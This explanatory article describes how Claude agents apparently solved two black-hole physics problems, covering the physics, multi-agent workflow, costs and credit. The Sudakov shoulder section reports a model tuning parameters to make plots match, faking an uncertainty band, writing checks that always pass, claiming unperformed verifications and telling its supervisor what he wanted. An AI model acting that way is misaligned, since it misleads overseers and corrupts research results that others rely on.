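# How Anthropic's Claude agents carried out the November 2026 black hole physics research

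## What Anthropic announced and the physics behind it

Anthropic, a San Francisco artificial intelligence company, makes the Claude family of large language models. In November 2026 it announced that Claude had solved two open problems in theoretical physics, both about black holes and the search for a theory that would unite gravity with quantum mechanics. Claude did the work as an agent, meaning a language model that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as code and search. Anthropic's main account is the post *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (17 November 2026).

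The first problem is about how a black hole forms in a hot, closed universe. In 1983 Stephen Hawking and Don Page showed that when the gas in such a universe is heated to a certain temperature, a black hole abruptly replaces it. Their method needs a smoothly curved spacetime, so it fails once the universe is so small that spacetime has no definite shape. Physicists found in 1999 that a transition happens in that regime too, but they could not tell whether it was abrupt or gradual. A group set out the deciding calculation in 2003, but it stayed unfinished, as Reed recounted in *Claude Fable 5.2 solves two black-hole problems* (2026). Claude finished the calculation and found that the switch is abrupt there as well.

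The second problem belongs to the modular bootstrap, a method for working out which quantum theories of a certain type, with one dimension of space, can exist. Some of these theories are equivalent to gravity in a universe with two dimensions of space instead of three. Physicists like this smaller universe because it still has black holes, but much of the mathematics can be done exactly. The method starts from a consistency condition that every theory of this type must satisfy, and it yields limits on the energies that the theory's particles and black holes can have.

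### Anti-de Sitter space and the Hawking–Page transition

A black hole has a temperature because quantum effects near its edge make it radiate. In ordinary space, it never settles into a stable balance with a surrounding gas. If it loses energy, it shrinks and gets hotter, so it radiates even faster. If it gains energy, it grows and cools, and then absorbs more.

Hawking and Page avoided this problem by working in anti-de Sitter space, which has the same negative curvature everywhere. Gravity there pulls back anything that travels outward, and even light reaches the edge and returns in a finite time. The space therefore acts like a box whose size, L, depends on the curvature. A large black hole in this box gets hotter as it gains energy, as ordinary matter does, so it can stay in equilibrium with hot gas forever.

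Whether the box holds gas or a black hole at a given temperature depends on the free energy F, which is the energy minus the temperature times the entropy. The state with the lower F wins. For a black hole of radius r in three dimensions of space, the free energy relative to the gas is

F = (r / 4G) × (1 − r² / L²),

where G is Newton's constant and the speed of light is 1. If r is smaller than L, F is positive and the gas wins. If r is larger than L, F is negative and the black hole wins. The changeover comes at r = L, which corresponds to a temperature of 1/(πL) in the units physicists use here. So at that temperature the preferred state jumps from no black hole at all to one whose radius equals the curvature scale of the whole space. Smaller black holes do not bridge the gap, because every one of them has a higher free energy than the gas.

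A jump of this sort is a first-order transition. Boiling water is an everyday example, because the water must absorb a fixed amount of heat at a single temperature before it all becomes steam. In a continuous transition, the new state grows gradually from zero as the temperature passes the threshold, as magnetism does in cooling iron.

### How a theory without gravity can answer the question

In 1997 the physicist Juan Maldacena proposed holographic duality, now the most useful tool in the subject. Under this duality, a theory of gravity inside anti-de Sitter space is exactly equivalent to a quantum theory without gravity on the boundary of that space. Each state in one theory corresponds to a state in the other with the same energy, so the two theories have the same partition function, the sum over all states that weights each one by its energy and the temperature. The partition function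 determines all of a system's equilibrium properties, including where its phase transitions occur and whether they are abrupt. Someone who can compute it for the boundary theory can therefore find the black hole's equilibrium properties without writing down an equation for curved spacetime.

The boundary theory is a conformal field theory, a quantum theory with no length scale, so its laws look the same at any magnification. The best-studied example is N = 4 super Yang–Mills theory, a relative of the theory of quarks and gluons. Its fields are large matrices with N rows and N columns, where N is different from the N in the theory's name. The boundary of the anti-de Sitter box is a sphere, so the theory is defined on a sphere.

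This theory has a cold phase and a hot phase. In the cold phase, the matrix fields appear only in combinations whose charges cancel, and the number of such combinations at a given energy does not grow with N. In the hot phase, the N² entries of the matrices move more or less independently, and the free energy grows as N². Physicists call the change from cold to hot the deconfinement transition. On the gravity side, N² corresponds to 1/G. The entropy of a hot gas does not depend on G, while the entropy of a black hole is its surface area divided by 4G, so the cold phase matches the gas and the hot phase matches the black hole. Edward Witten drew this conclusion in 1998, and physicists have since treated the Hawking–Page transition and the deconfinement transition as two descriptions of the same event.

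### Weak and strong coupling

The two descriptions are equivalent, but they are rarely both easy to use. Which is easier depends on the 't Hooft coupling, λ, which sets how strongly the particles of the boundary theory interact. In the N = 4 theory, λ also fixes L, the size of the universe on the gravity side. L is the fourth root of λ when measured in units of the length of a string, the basic object of the gravity theory.

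If λ is large, the universe is many string lengths across and Einstein's equations hold. Hawking and Page's kind of calculation is then reliable, but the boundary theory's particles interact strongly, which makes their behaviour hard to calculate. If λ is small, the universe is less than one string length across and its geometry loses meaning. Reed said the gravity calculation is impossible in this case, but the quantum side can still be calculated in principle. The boundary theory's particles hardly interact, so physicists can work out their behaviour as a series in powers of λ.

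A result found at weak or strong coupling may not hold at the other extreme. The free energy of the hot N = 4 theory is an example. *Background Effects on Thermal Free Energy in Conformal Field Theories* (2026) calculates a "thermal charge", a measure of how many degrees of freedom take part in the heat, of 15N² at weak coupling with no background field. The standard black hole calculation at strong coupling gives a value that also grows as N², but is only three-quarters as large. Abruptness could likewise have persisted or disappeared between the two extremes, and no one could know which before doing the calculation.

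At the weak-coupling end, *The Hagedorn Transition, Deconfinement and N=4 SYM Theory* (Sundborg, 1999) calculated the free energy on a sphere without interactions and found a deconfinement transition when N is large. At any finite N the change is slightly smeared out, so the transition is sharp only in the large-N limit. Zero coupling lies exactly on the border between a first-order and a continuous transition, and even a very weak interaction makes the transition one or the other.

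The 2003 study found that there is either one first-order transition or two continuous ones at slightly different temperatures, depending on the sign of a single number, the quartic coefficient b. *A first order deconfinement transition in large N Yang-Mills theory* (2005) settled the simpler case of pure Yang–Mills theory, which has only gluon-like fields, by computing the necessary terms and finding a first-order transition. The calculation had to go to three loops, the third level of approximation, because the first level gave a result precisely on the border between the two cases. The supersymmetric theory remained unsettled. It has more kinds of field, and therefore more terms to compute, and its gravitational counterpart contains the known black holes.

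| | Strong coupling (large λ) | Weak coupling (small λ) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the universe on the gravity side | Many string lengths | Less than one string length |
| Description in which one can calculate | Gravity | The boundary theory |
| First sign of a transition | Hawking and Page, 1983 | Sundborg, 1999 |
| Type of transition | First-order | First-order, from Claude's calculation of 2026 |

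Claude's value of b is negative, which means there is one abrupt, or first-order, transition. Reed fairly described the outcome as the same sudden switch at both extremes of λ. The simplest possibility is that the transition stays first-order for every λ in between. Agreement at the two ends makes that more plausible but does not prove it, since the order could in principle change and then change back. At the weak-coupling end, the hot phase still has its N² degrees of freedom, but it is not an ordinary black hole because there is no smooth spacetime there. It turns into a recognisable black hole as λ grows.

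### The idea of the modular bootstrap

The second problem also rests on holographic duality, but in fewer dimensions. Its conformal field theory has one dimension of space and the universe with gravity has two, compared with three for the N = 4 theory and four for its gravity partner. The strategy also differs, because the Hawking–Page problem involves calculating with a particular theory, while a bootstrap involves working out what any consistent theory of the right type must look like.

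The condition comes from studying the theory at a fixed temperature, with its one dimension of space closed into a circle. In the mathematics of such a system, time also closes into a circle, which is shorter at higher temperatures. Together the two circles make a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Nothing on the torus distinguishes the space circle from the time circle, so swapping them must leave the partition function unchanged. The swap turns a short time circle into a long one, and so a high temperature into a low one. The theory's behaviour when it is hot, which depends mostly on its heavy states, must therefore agree with its behaviour when it is cold, which depends on the light ones.

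That demand is strong enough that a physicist can write down a list of energies, test it, and rule it out without knowing what the theory is made of. On the gravity side, the light states are particles in an almost empty universe and the heavy ones include black holes, so a limit on the list is a limit on what a universe with quantum gravity can contain. The central question is how far above empty space the first genuinely new state can lie, a distance called the spectral gap. *The Spectral Edge at Large Central Charge and Black Hole Statistics* (2026), a paper from the month before Anthropic's announcement, calls this the "flagship question" of the programme.

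### The dates, the documents and the name of the model

The earliest dated document is a preprint on the phase transition, whose first version is dated 7 November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and a sister model, Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. That evening, Boero (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 et Mythos 5.2 lancés en même temps par Anthropic*, summed up the launch in terms of speed, price, coding and cybersecurity. But early on 10 November, the headline of RT en Español's *Las IA de Anthropic resuelven problemas de agujeros negros* (2026) credited Anthropic's models with solving previously unsolved black hole problems. The detailed post followed on 17 November.

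Readers have to piece together how the work was done from these documents. The post of 17 November is the company's own description, for general readers, of how its model worked. It has a section headed "A note about Claude's methods", followed by a section on each problem. The post links to two preprints, which contain the derivations. They are on Hexagon, a repository for research in mathematics and theoretical computer science that now also accepts mathematical and quantum physics. Hexagon also labels its deposits. For example, one work of 10 November in its *Quantum Physics* listing has the labels "Primarily AI-generated text" and "Human understanding: no parts".

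The preprint of 7 November also has some information about the process, which reached the press through EconoTimes' *Anthropic Credits Claude Fable 5.2 for Weak-Coupling Physics Result* (2026). It includes the value of b and briefly states how a physicist and a second Claude calculation checked the result. The release announcement of 9 November is less useful here, and matters mainly because it credits Fable 5.2 and shows that customers could use the model from that day. Press stories add little, though Reed passed on that Claude ran a small research group made up of copies of itself.

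According to EconoTimes, the preprint attributes the calculation to an internal Claude research model and gives no version. Anthropic credited Claude Fable 5.2, a released model, both at the launch and in its 17 November post. The post's page title and summary include "Claude Fable 5.2", but its headline and opening sentence use only "Claude". It remains unclear how the released model relates to the internal one.

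The internal research model was probably Fable 5.2 or an early version of it. The preprint is older than the release, the calculation must be older still, and an unreleased model has no public name to put in a paper. Anthropic may instead have used a separate research system and credited the closest product it sells. The difference matters to other physicists because they can try the same problem on the same model if the first explanation is correct. If the second is correct, a failed attempt with Fable 5.2 would tell them very little about the original work.

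## The agents, their tools and the computing they used

According to Reed, Claude and a small research group of its copies worked out almost every piece of the phase-transition calculation on their own. Each copy is another run of the same model, with the same training and therefore the same knowledge and weaknesses. The copies differ only in the text they read, which consists of their instructions, the files they open and the output of the programs they run.

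A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and this limit is the main reason to use several copies. A calculation with thousands of pages of algebra does not fit in one window, but a single term usually does. Commonly, one copy keeps the overall plan and starts others, called subagents, with written instructions for each. A subagent may read papers and run programs for an hour, then return a page of results. The first copy reads only that page, so its window fills much more slowly.

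Reed's wording suggests this kind of arrangement, with one copy in charge. Claude also approached the phase-transition problem in at least two separate ways, since EconoTimes reported that a second Claude calculation reached the same coefficient by a different method. Neither account gives the number of copies, their individual tasks, their running time, the cost or the software used.

An earlier mathematics project gives a better idea of how such a group can divide its work. In 2026 an unreleased Claude model used about 60 subagents to raise the proven share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros that lie on a certain line from 41.6% to 67.2%. By Anthropic's count, two of them developed the key ideas, 13 contributed ideas to those two, 30 tried to find new ideas and failed, and 13 checked the work. The model had tried 650 ideas without success before it organised the subagents, according to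 Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. The project was a search for a new argument, where most attempts fail. A calculation with a known method needs fewer subagents to look for ideas and more to do the sums.

### Tools

A language model writes its answer one small piece of text at a time, and in a long stretch of algebra it will eventually drop a sign or a factor. An agent can avoid most of these slips by writing a program and running it. Symbolic algebra software keeps expressions exact, so it can multiply out fifty brackets without losing a term or rounding a fraction. Numerical code evaluates integrals that have no neat formula, to as many decimal places as the problem needs. Literature search supplies known results and, just as important, definitions. An agent that takes up a calculation from 2003 has to use the 2003 study's normalisation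 or convert carefully between that and its own.

Physicists have also begun to write specialised software for this way of working. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) describes BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations that came out about six weeks before Anthropic's November post. Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, built the toolkit after he stopped pushing Claude towards his own problems and let it look for problems that suited it. Similar calculations arise in very different fields, so Claude soon found uses for the toolkit in ecology and population genetics. Many of the results were correct but of little interest to specialists in those fields until Schwartz asked them what they wanted to know.

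In an earlier project, in December 2025, Schwartz supervised Claude Opus 4.5, a much older model, through a calculation about the debris from electron–positron collisions. Claude compiled an old Fortran simulation program, wrote scripts to analyse its output, and produced Python plots and Mathematica notebooks. It ran the code well but struggled with normalisation, including simple factors of 2. Software will not catch a wrong factor in its input, because it only carries out the calculation it is given.

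### The nine-loop calculation

The best-documented Claude calculation close to the November work concerns the same N = 4 theory. It began with a public challenge from Matt von Hippel, a former theoretical physicist who is now a science writer. On 7 August 2026 he listed some unsolved problems from his old field and said he would take notice if AI solved them. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026) explained that he wanted to see a language model make progress on something he knew was hard because he had tried something similar. He also wanted the difficulty to lie in the amount of computation, since nobody can say how hard a new idea is to find until someone has found it. The computing had to be within an ordinary academic's budget.

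One of the problems was a scattering amplitude for six particles. Physicists use an amplitude to work out how likely particles are to collide and come out in a particular way, for example with two going in and four coming out. They calculate it loop by loop, as in the pure Yang–Mills calculation. Each extra loop makes the work far longer, and most calculations stop at two or three, as 张 (2026) explained in *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算*, written for the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily. The N = 4 theory is simple enough for calculations to go much further when N is large. A team around Lance Dixon, of Stanford and the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory, had reached three loops in 2011 and eight in 2023, so nine was the next step. Von Hippel had co-written the papers on five, six and seven loops.

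At this level physicists use a bootstrap, which has the same logic as the modular bootstrap but different equations. Von Hippel's blog, 4gravitons (2016), described the method while his group was still using it:

1. Start with a very general guess, built from a family of functions that suits six-particle collisions, with an unknown number in front of each function.
2. Bring in a fact that the true answer must satisfy. When two particles are close to lining up, for example, the amplitude has to match a result that physicists already have from another method.
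3. Throw out every version of the guess that fails, and repeat with further facts until one version is left.

The guess is hard to handle because it is so large. Physicists can encode each function as a set of "words" in an alphabet of nine letters, and at L loops each word has 2L letters. At nine loops each word has 18 letters, which allows about 150 million billion possible words. Known rules exclude nearly all of them before the main calculation starts, but the number left is still enormous. One part of Claude's answer expands to 30 billion terms, according to 新智元's *Claude刷新物理学世界纪录！单挑基于杨振宁理论9圈难题* (2026).

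Two physicists at Anthropic took up the challenge. They ran Claude Fable 5.1, a public model, on Claude Science, the company's system for researchers. They described the problem in a single sentence and then asked only for a progress report every few hours. Claude ran for several days. It did the calculation by two independent routes, which agreed on every one of the more than 100,000 non-zero coefficients. 张 put the cost at $1,000 to $2,000 for each route and a few thousand dollars in total. By the end of August the two physicists had told von Hippel they were done, and Anthropic announced the result on 25 September.

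The answer is solid, because Dixon verified it independently and the files are public, but the account of the process comes mostly from Anthropic. Von Hippel said on his blog, in *It Got to My Field* (4gravitons, 2026), that the company paid him for his guest post and that he had not seen the model's logs. But he signed nothing, he kept control of the message, and the staff could look up details immediately when he asked. He also pointed out that anyone can try a similar problem on a public model, so an exaggeration would soon be discovered. That seems right to me for the set-up, though such a test wouldn't show how many failed attempts came first.

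The nine-loop calculation needed neither a great deal of computer power nor a new technique to get around that requirement, although von Hippel had expected it to need one or the other. The method was a clear procedure that people had refined over several papers, and another group got most of the same result at about the same time with much less help from AI. Claude added the ability to carry out a long procedure consistently, with very little supervision and on a small budget. The phase-transition problem called for much the same ability, since it too came with a published procedure.

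### Dividing a calculation with thousands of terms

Anyone who gives agents a sum with thousands of terms has to decide how long each run should be. In a single long run, the copy that chose the definitions also uses them, and it can reuse an integral from term 40 when the same integral turns up in term 900. But the context window can fill up, and early details then drop out. Opus 4.5 could not manage a long run at all. Schwartz split his project into 102 tasks in seven stages, and even then Claude said it had finished the first stage after 7 of that stage's 14 tasks. In the second stage it crashed and lost its context.

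He dealt with this by keeping the memory outside the model. Claude wrote a file for each task and a summary for each stage, and read the earlier summary before starting anything new, so a crash would lose only one task's work rather than the whole calculation. This is less necessary with newer models, as the several days of work on nine loops show, but short tasks still suit a sum whose terms are independent, because many copies of Claude can work on them at the same time.

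Copies that work at the same time need shared notes. If one copy defines a field with an extra factor of 2, its term will be wrong when added to the rest, even if its algebra is perfect. Writing the definitions down helps, although Schwartz found that Claude kept reverting to textbook conventions even with a written list. Shared notes can also help agents catch mistakes. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, Maier (2026) described an experiment in which 936 agents shared a preprint server and chat rooms for twelve weeks. They kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files behind them. In the first laboratory to join, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication.

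A mistake in the notes, however, reaches everyone who uses them. Schwartz's paper had a wrong formula near the beginning, which Claude had carried over from a different physical system, and every later result depended on it. Isolated workers help protect against this. If a sum has 1,000 terms and a worker gets each one right 999 times in 1,000, the chance that the whole sum is right is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. Two isolated workers could instead each calculate every term and redo any on which they differ. If their slips are independent, both will get the same term wrong one time in a million, and the chance of this happening anywhere in the sum is about 0.1%.

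Copies of one model are not fully independent, so the gain is smaller than it would be if they were. Schwartz found places where even models from three different companies, Claude, GPT and Gemini, had all missed the same terms. Giving the second agent a different method helps more than giving it a separate context window, because different methods can go wrong in different places.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools that take a well-defined request and return a well-defined result, but have trouble when they must deal with one another as long-lived equals with no clear hierarchy. Calculating a single term in a long sum is an ideal request to hand to another agent, which receives the definitions and the term and returns an expression or a number. A coordinator can also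 keep the master list of terms, which matters because omitting a term does as much damage as getting one wrong.

Agents working as equals have an advantage when nobody knows how to solve the problem, because they will at least fail in different ways, whereas a coordinator with a bad plan sends every worker in the wrong direction. The method for the phase transition was largely laid out, so a coordinator with short tasks, common definitions and a separate second calculation looks like the natural choice. The little that Reed and EconoTimes reported is consistent with that arrangement.

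### Tokens, time and money

Developers measure a language model's work in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. Three earlier Claude projects give a sense of how many tokens are involved.

| Project | Model | Way of working | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collider calculation (Schwartz) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 102 tasks under close supervision | 36 million tokens, over 40 processor hours, two weeks |
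| Zeta function bound (Channel Insider) | Unreleased research model | Two sessions, about 60 subagents | 31 million output tokens |
| Nine-loop amplitude (张) | Claude Fable 5.1 | One-sentence prompt, two routes | Several days, $1,000 to $2,000 per route |

The zeta function figure counts only the text the model wrote, about 23 million words. Schwartz's total may also include text the model read, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable. Much of his total was repetition, because the paper went through more than 110 drafts.

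Von Hippel noted on 4gravitons that at least 90% of the computing cost for nine loops went on running the language model. On a bill of $1,000, that leaves $100 or less for the algebra. He found it odd to spend ten times as much computing power as the job would have needed with a human programmer, but remarked that he had applied for grants with larger yearly travel budgets. The price of such work therefore depends mainly on how much the agents read and write, so dead ends and repeated attempts are expensive, and a larger group of copies costs more even if the calculation stays the same.

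Von Hippel contrasted the roughly $1,000 cost of nine loops with the $15 million that OpenAI spent on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The phase-transition calculation probably cost thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, because it had a published starting point and used a small group of agents. This is only a guess from similar work, and an internal research model may cost more to run than a public one. The modular bootstrap problem is harder to estimate, because the cost of looking for a new argument depends on how many attempts fail first.

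## Who chose the problems and how much people guided the work

Headlines credited both November results to Claude, but a model can have full freedom in one part of a research project and none in another. A project involves choosing a problem and a method, carrying out the derivation, finding and correcting mistakes, deciding when the work is finished, and writing the paper. In the nine-loop calculation, Claude worked for days on a one-sentence request, but von Hippel had chosen the problem, and the method came from a series of published papers.

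Reed made the broadest claim about Claude's independence in November, writing that Claude worked out almost every piece of the phase-transition calculation by itself. This covers the derivation and some of the correction of mistakes, because Reed added that Claude checked its mathematics against known results. It does not cover the choice of problem or method, since both come before the calculation.

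The word "almost" also implies that somebody supplied whatever Claude did not, and Reed did not identify that part. It may have been trivial, such as a reminder about a convention, or it may have been the step that made all the others possible. Counting the pieces Claude supplied cannot show which. In the collider project with Opus 4.5, Claude did nearly all of the algebra, but the paper would have been wrong without two sentences from Schwartz.

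### Who did what in November

Physicists posed the phase-transition question two decades before Claude answered it. Reed did not name anyone who took part in the 2026 work, so it is unclear who gave Claude the problem. Physicists on Anthropic's staff are the most likely candidates, since two of them set up the nine-loop run and the company's Science team published the November post. Claude could also have found the problem in the literature, but specialists had known about the calculation since 2003 and probably did not need Claude to find it.

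People had also chosen most of the method. *The Hagedorn/Deconfinement Phase Transition* (2003) set out the calculation for a whole class of weakly interacting theories on closed spaces, so physicists already knew what to compute for the supersymmetric theory. In 2005, *A first order deconfinement transition in large N Yang-Mills theory* gave them good reason to think the computation was feasible. Either Claude or a person could have made the remaining choices, which were how to organise the terms and which different method to use for the second calculation that EconoTimes reported.

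Claude and a physicist shared the job of correcting mistakes. Claude compared its work with known results and recalculated the coefficient, and the physicist checked the outcome. Deciding when to stop was probably easy, because a coefficient has a definite value and the work is finished when the sum includes every term and the two methods agree.

Reed's claim does not extend to the modular bootstrap, and he did not describe how the work on that problem was divided. How much help Claude needed on one problem is also a poor guide to how much it needed on the other. A person can hand over a long sum with a page of definitions and leave, but a search for a new argument may need someone to notice which of many half-finished ideas is worth pursuing, unless the agent can test the ideas itself.

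### Why both problems suited agents

In his account of the collider project, Schwartz argued that theoretical physics is difficult for AI because its problems can be vaguer than those of mathematics. A physicist often has to choose an approximation or rely on intuition about how nature behaves, with no formal proof to search for. He expected AI to do better on problems with an established framework and a well-defined goal. The phase-transition problem closely fits that description, because the answer depended on the sign of one number and the meaning of each sign had been published before the work began.

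The target was less definite in OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory. In 2026 the company submitted a computer-checked proof that the quantum version of the theory exists, and five physicists reviewed it. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, reported that the formal proof's validity was easy to establish, because a computer can check it, but that it was hard to decide whether the theorem proved was the one announced. OpenAI's formal statement was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. Physicists had already done the equivalent work of defining the target for the phase transition, in 2003.

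The modular bootstrap also gave Claude a framework. Its consistency condition is an equation, so a proposed limit on the energies either follows from it or does not. Physicists had agreed for years on which limits they most wanted to know.

In October 2026 Schwartz called such problems "Claude-shaped", meaning that they suit the abilities of current language models. He had noticed that academic scientists often feel a disconnect between the rapid progress they hear about in AI and their experience of trying the models in their own work. BootLoops came from his decision to look for problems that suited the model.

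The toolkit also shows the risk of letting Claude choose the problem, because specialists had to steer it towards questions that mattered to them. Claude could see where a calculation applied, but not necessarily whether anyone needed the answer. The two November problems did not test its ability to judge that, because physicists had already cared about them for years.

The fit between problem and model also limits what can be concluded from the two successes. A company that wants to show what its model can do will naturally pick problems that suit the model, and two solved problems are weaker evidence if there were fifty attempts than if there were three. Even the public challenge that led to the nine-loop result gave Anthropic's physicists some choice, because von Hippel had listed several problems. The one they took up is close to Schwartz's idea of a Claude-shaped problem, although von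 Hippel chose it as a hard test.

### The Sudakov shoulder project

The physicist Schwartz ran his collider project with Claude in December 2025, less than a year before the November results, and had to watch it at almost every step. He published his account the following March. He chose the problem as he would for a graduate student. Second-year students get projects with established methods and a clear endpoint, often follow-ups to earlier studies. Older students get open-ended problems, where they have to choose a direction and sometimes discover that the original question was wrong. Schwartz gave Claude a second-year problem and deliberately picked one he was confident he could solve himself.

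The problem concerned the C-parameter, a single number that describes the shape of the spray of particles from an electron–positron collision. Experiments have measured very precisely how often each value occurs. The theory of the strong nuclear force should predict the same distribution, but physicists can calculate it only approximately, as a series of ever smaller corrections. At a kink in the distribution called the Sudakov shoulder, the corrections stop getting smaller and the series no longer gives a usable prediction. Physicists fix this with resummation, which means finding the pattern in the terms that cause the problem and adding them all up.

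Schwartz first asked for the whole paper in one prompt, including the derivation, the numerical checks and the final plot, but every leading model failed. He then tested whether coaching would work, under strict rules. He could give Claude only text prompts, and could not edit any files himself or paste in his own calculations. He could paste in work by GPT or Gemini if he had obtained it with text prompts too.

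The plan came mostly from the models. Schwartz asked Claude, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.0 for separate outlines, had them merge the best ideas, and then had Claude break the result into 102 tasks. Claude revised the plan as it learned more. Each stage took 15 to 35 minutes, and by the end of the third day there was a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references.

By 22 December the draft looked professional. When Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make its plots match instead of looking for the errors that made them differ. The worst example was a plot with an uncertainty band, which is normally calculated by varying the energy scales and seeing how far the prediction moves. Claude decided that one of the variations was too large and dropped it, then adjusted the curve because it still wasn't smooth enough. The plot looked excellent, but Schwartz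 concluded that he would have to check every step himself.

Several of Claude's checks were worthless. When asked to confirm that its formulas agreed with simpler known ones, Claude produced documents containing coefficients that were not in the paper. In another case, it wrote the prediction as a known part multiplied by a correction factor. Any formula of that form reduces to the known part when the factor is 1, so it would pass the test whether or not the physics was right. Claude also asserted that low-energy radiation changes the C-parameter in proportion to the radiation's energy. When Schwartz made it start again from first principles, it found that the change depends on the square of the momentum out of the event plane.

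The most serious mistake was a wrong factorization formula near the beginning of the paper. This formula splits the prediction into factors for the initial collision, the jets of particles and the low-energy radiation, so that a physicist can calculate each on its own. Schwartz needed hours to establish that the formula was at fault, but his correction was two sentences long. He told Claude that its treatment of particles moving along the jets was wrong and that it needed to derive a new factor for them. Claude then repaired the formula and recalculated everything that depended on it.

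Schwartz therefore did very little of the paper's algebra, but he was responsible for much of its correctness. He also had to tell Claude which tests are standard in the field, such as checking whether the answer reduces to the known one in the right limit. He estimated that a student who didn't know these tests might have needed two weeks for each, while Claude did each one in about five minutes. But almost every test exposed another bug, and Claude tended to stop looking once it had found one. If he pressed it too hard on a point, it eventually gave him the answer he seemed to want.

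This work took two weeks and produced a paper that he thought would normally have taken a year. The paper contains a new factorization theorem and predictions that experimenters can test, and other physicists have begun to use it. He concluded that AI was not yet doing science from end to end.

### What had changed by November

| Decision | Sudakov shoulder, December 2025 | Nine loops, August 2026 | Phase transition, November 2026 |
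|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Schwartz, who could have solved it himself | Von Hippel listed it and two Anthropic physicists took it up | Physicists posed it in 2003 |
| Choosing the method | Three language models drafted a plan and Schwartz enforced it | Earlier papers | Mostly the papers of 2003 and 2005 |
| Deriving | Claude, with GPT for the hardest integral | Claude | Claude, for almost every piece |
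| Correcting mistakes | Mostly Schwartz, with help from GPT and Gemini | Claude, by comparing two routes | Claude, then a physicist |
| Knowing when to stop | Schwartz | Two routes agreed | Two methods agreed |

People were still setting the questions in August, and had also posed the phase-transition problem. Schwartz's safeguard in December was that he could do the whole calculation himself, but nobody had ever finished the phase-transition calculation, so no supervisor could compare Claude's answer with a known one. Confidence in the answer had to come from agreement between calculations and from the physicist's check.

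Claude also needed far less instruction. In December 2025, no leading model could produce the Sudakov shoulder paper from a single prompt. Eight months later, one sentence was enough for Claude to get the nine-loop result. Part of that difference is due to the task, since Schwartz had asked for a finished paper with simulations and uncertainty bands, while the nine-loop task was to find the next entry in a series of results that already had eight.

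The biggest change was in how mistakes were corrected. Opus 4.5 would report that it had verified something when it had not, and Schwartz had to catch it. By August, Claude was running two full calculations and comparing them coefficient by coefficient. That check is much harder to fudge, as long as neither calculation has access to the other's answer. Otherwise, a model that adjusts its parameters until a plot looks right could also adjust the second derivation until it gives the expected number.

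Some of this progress came from better models and some from better-suited problems. Every coefficient in the nine-loop amplitude is exact, as is the phase-transition coefficient, so two copies of Claude can compare their answers and immediately see whether they agree. An uncertainty band has no exact value. It depends on conventions about how far to vary each scale, and Schwartz found that a wrong band can look just like a right one. If Anthropic had given the same model an open-ended problem about collider data, a physicist would probably have had to step in more often, though perhaps still much less often than in December.

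A clean test would be to rerun the Sudakov shoulder project with a late-2026 model under Schwartz's rules and count the corrections. A model with literature search would find the published paper, which could compromise the test, but a similar calculation for another measure of the spray would work instead.

### Authorship and credit

Schwartz wanted to list Claude as a co-author of his paper, but the rules of arXiv, the server where most physicists post their papers before peer review, did not allow it. According to *preprint servers of AI generated papers*, arXiv requires authors to disclose any significant use of generative AI and to take full responsibility for the content, however they produced it. It does not accept AI tools as authors because a language model cannot take responsibility for a paper. Schwartz thought this was a good point, but he noted that graduate students often appear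 as authors of papers they don't fully understand, and that everyone knows to blame the supervisor when something is wrong.

In 2026 arXiv added a penalty to these rules. Authors can be suspended for a year if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they submitted unchecked output from a language model, CERN Courier (2026) reported. Such evidence includes made-up references and notes the model left in the text, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. After the suspension, arXiv accepts further papers from them only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted those papers, according to The Aperiodical. The policy catches visible carelessness, so Schwartz's draft of 22 December, which looked professional but had faults in its physics, might well have escaped it.

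The two November preprints are on Hexagon, which lists each work as "Contributed by" someone. That wording suits a person who deposits a text they did not write, and may be one reason Anthropic used the site. Software screens each deposit, and for now a human moderator also looks at it, but Hexagon does no peer review, so acceptance does not mean that anyone has judged the work correct or new. Readers therefore depend heavily on what the contributors disclose.

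Schwartz's acknowledgment is a good example of disclosure. He names the model, its version and the software he ran it in, and credits Claude with doing all the calculations, making the figures and preparing the manuscript. He says he conceived and directed the project and validated the results, and he accepts full responsibility for them.

Even so, the acknowledgment simplifies what happened. It credits Claude with calculating the low-energy radiation factor, but Schwartz explains in his longer account that GPT solved the integral and Claude incorporated the solution. It also omits the faked uncertainty band and the wrong central formula, which physicists know about only because Schwartz wrote a separate article about how the work went.

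The 7 November preprint is less specific, since it gives no version for its internal research model. According to EconoTimes, a machine did the derivation and a person examined the result.

Hexagon's labels for AI-generated text and human understanding don't show who chose the problem or who caught the mistakes. But the "no parts" label on the quantum physics deposit of 10 November indicates that there may be nobody who can explain a doubtful step. Schwartz's acknowledgment did not need to cover this because he had checked everything himself.

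A statement that covered each decision separately would be more useful than any of these. It would name who posed the question and who chose the method, give the model's version, and list the corrections people made. For a project like Schwartz's, it would take about a page and would show that the supervisor's few sentences mattered more than their length suggests.

Earlier physicists also have a claim to credit. Douglas and colleagues found that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the work its construction was based on. Similarly, a headline saying that Claude solved the phase transition problem would leave out the people who reduced it to the sign of one number. Reed mentioned that a group had set out the calculation in 2003, but he did not name its members. Models may also need prompting to credit earlier work. One of Schwartz's instructions to Claude while they revised the paper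 was to be more positive about previous work.

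## The calculation that settled the order of the phase transition

In 1999, Sundborg found a zero-coupling counterpart to the Hawking–Page transition of 1983, in the N = 4 theory and in a wide class of toy models. The details of a theory evidently matter little until its particles interact.

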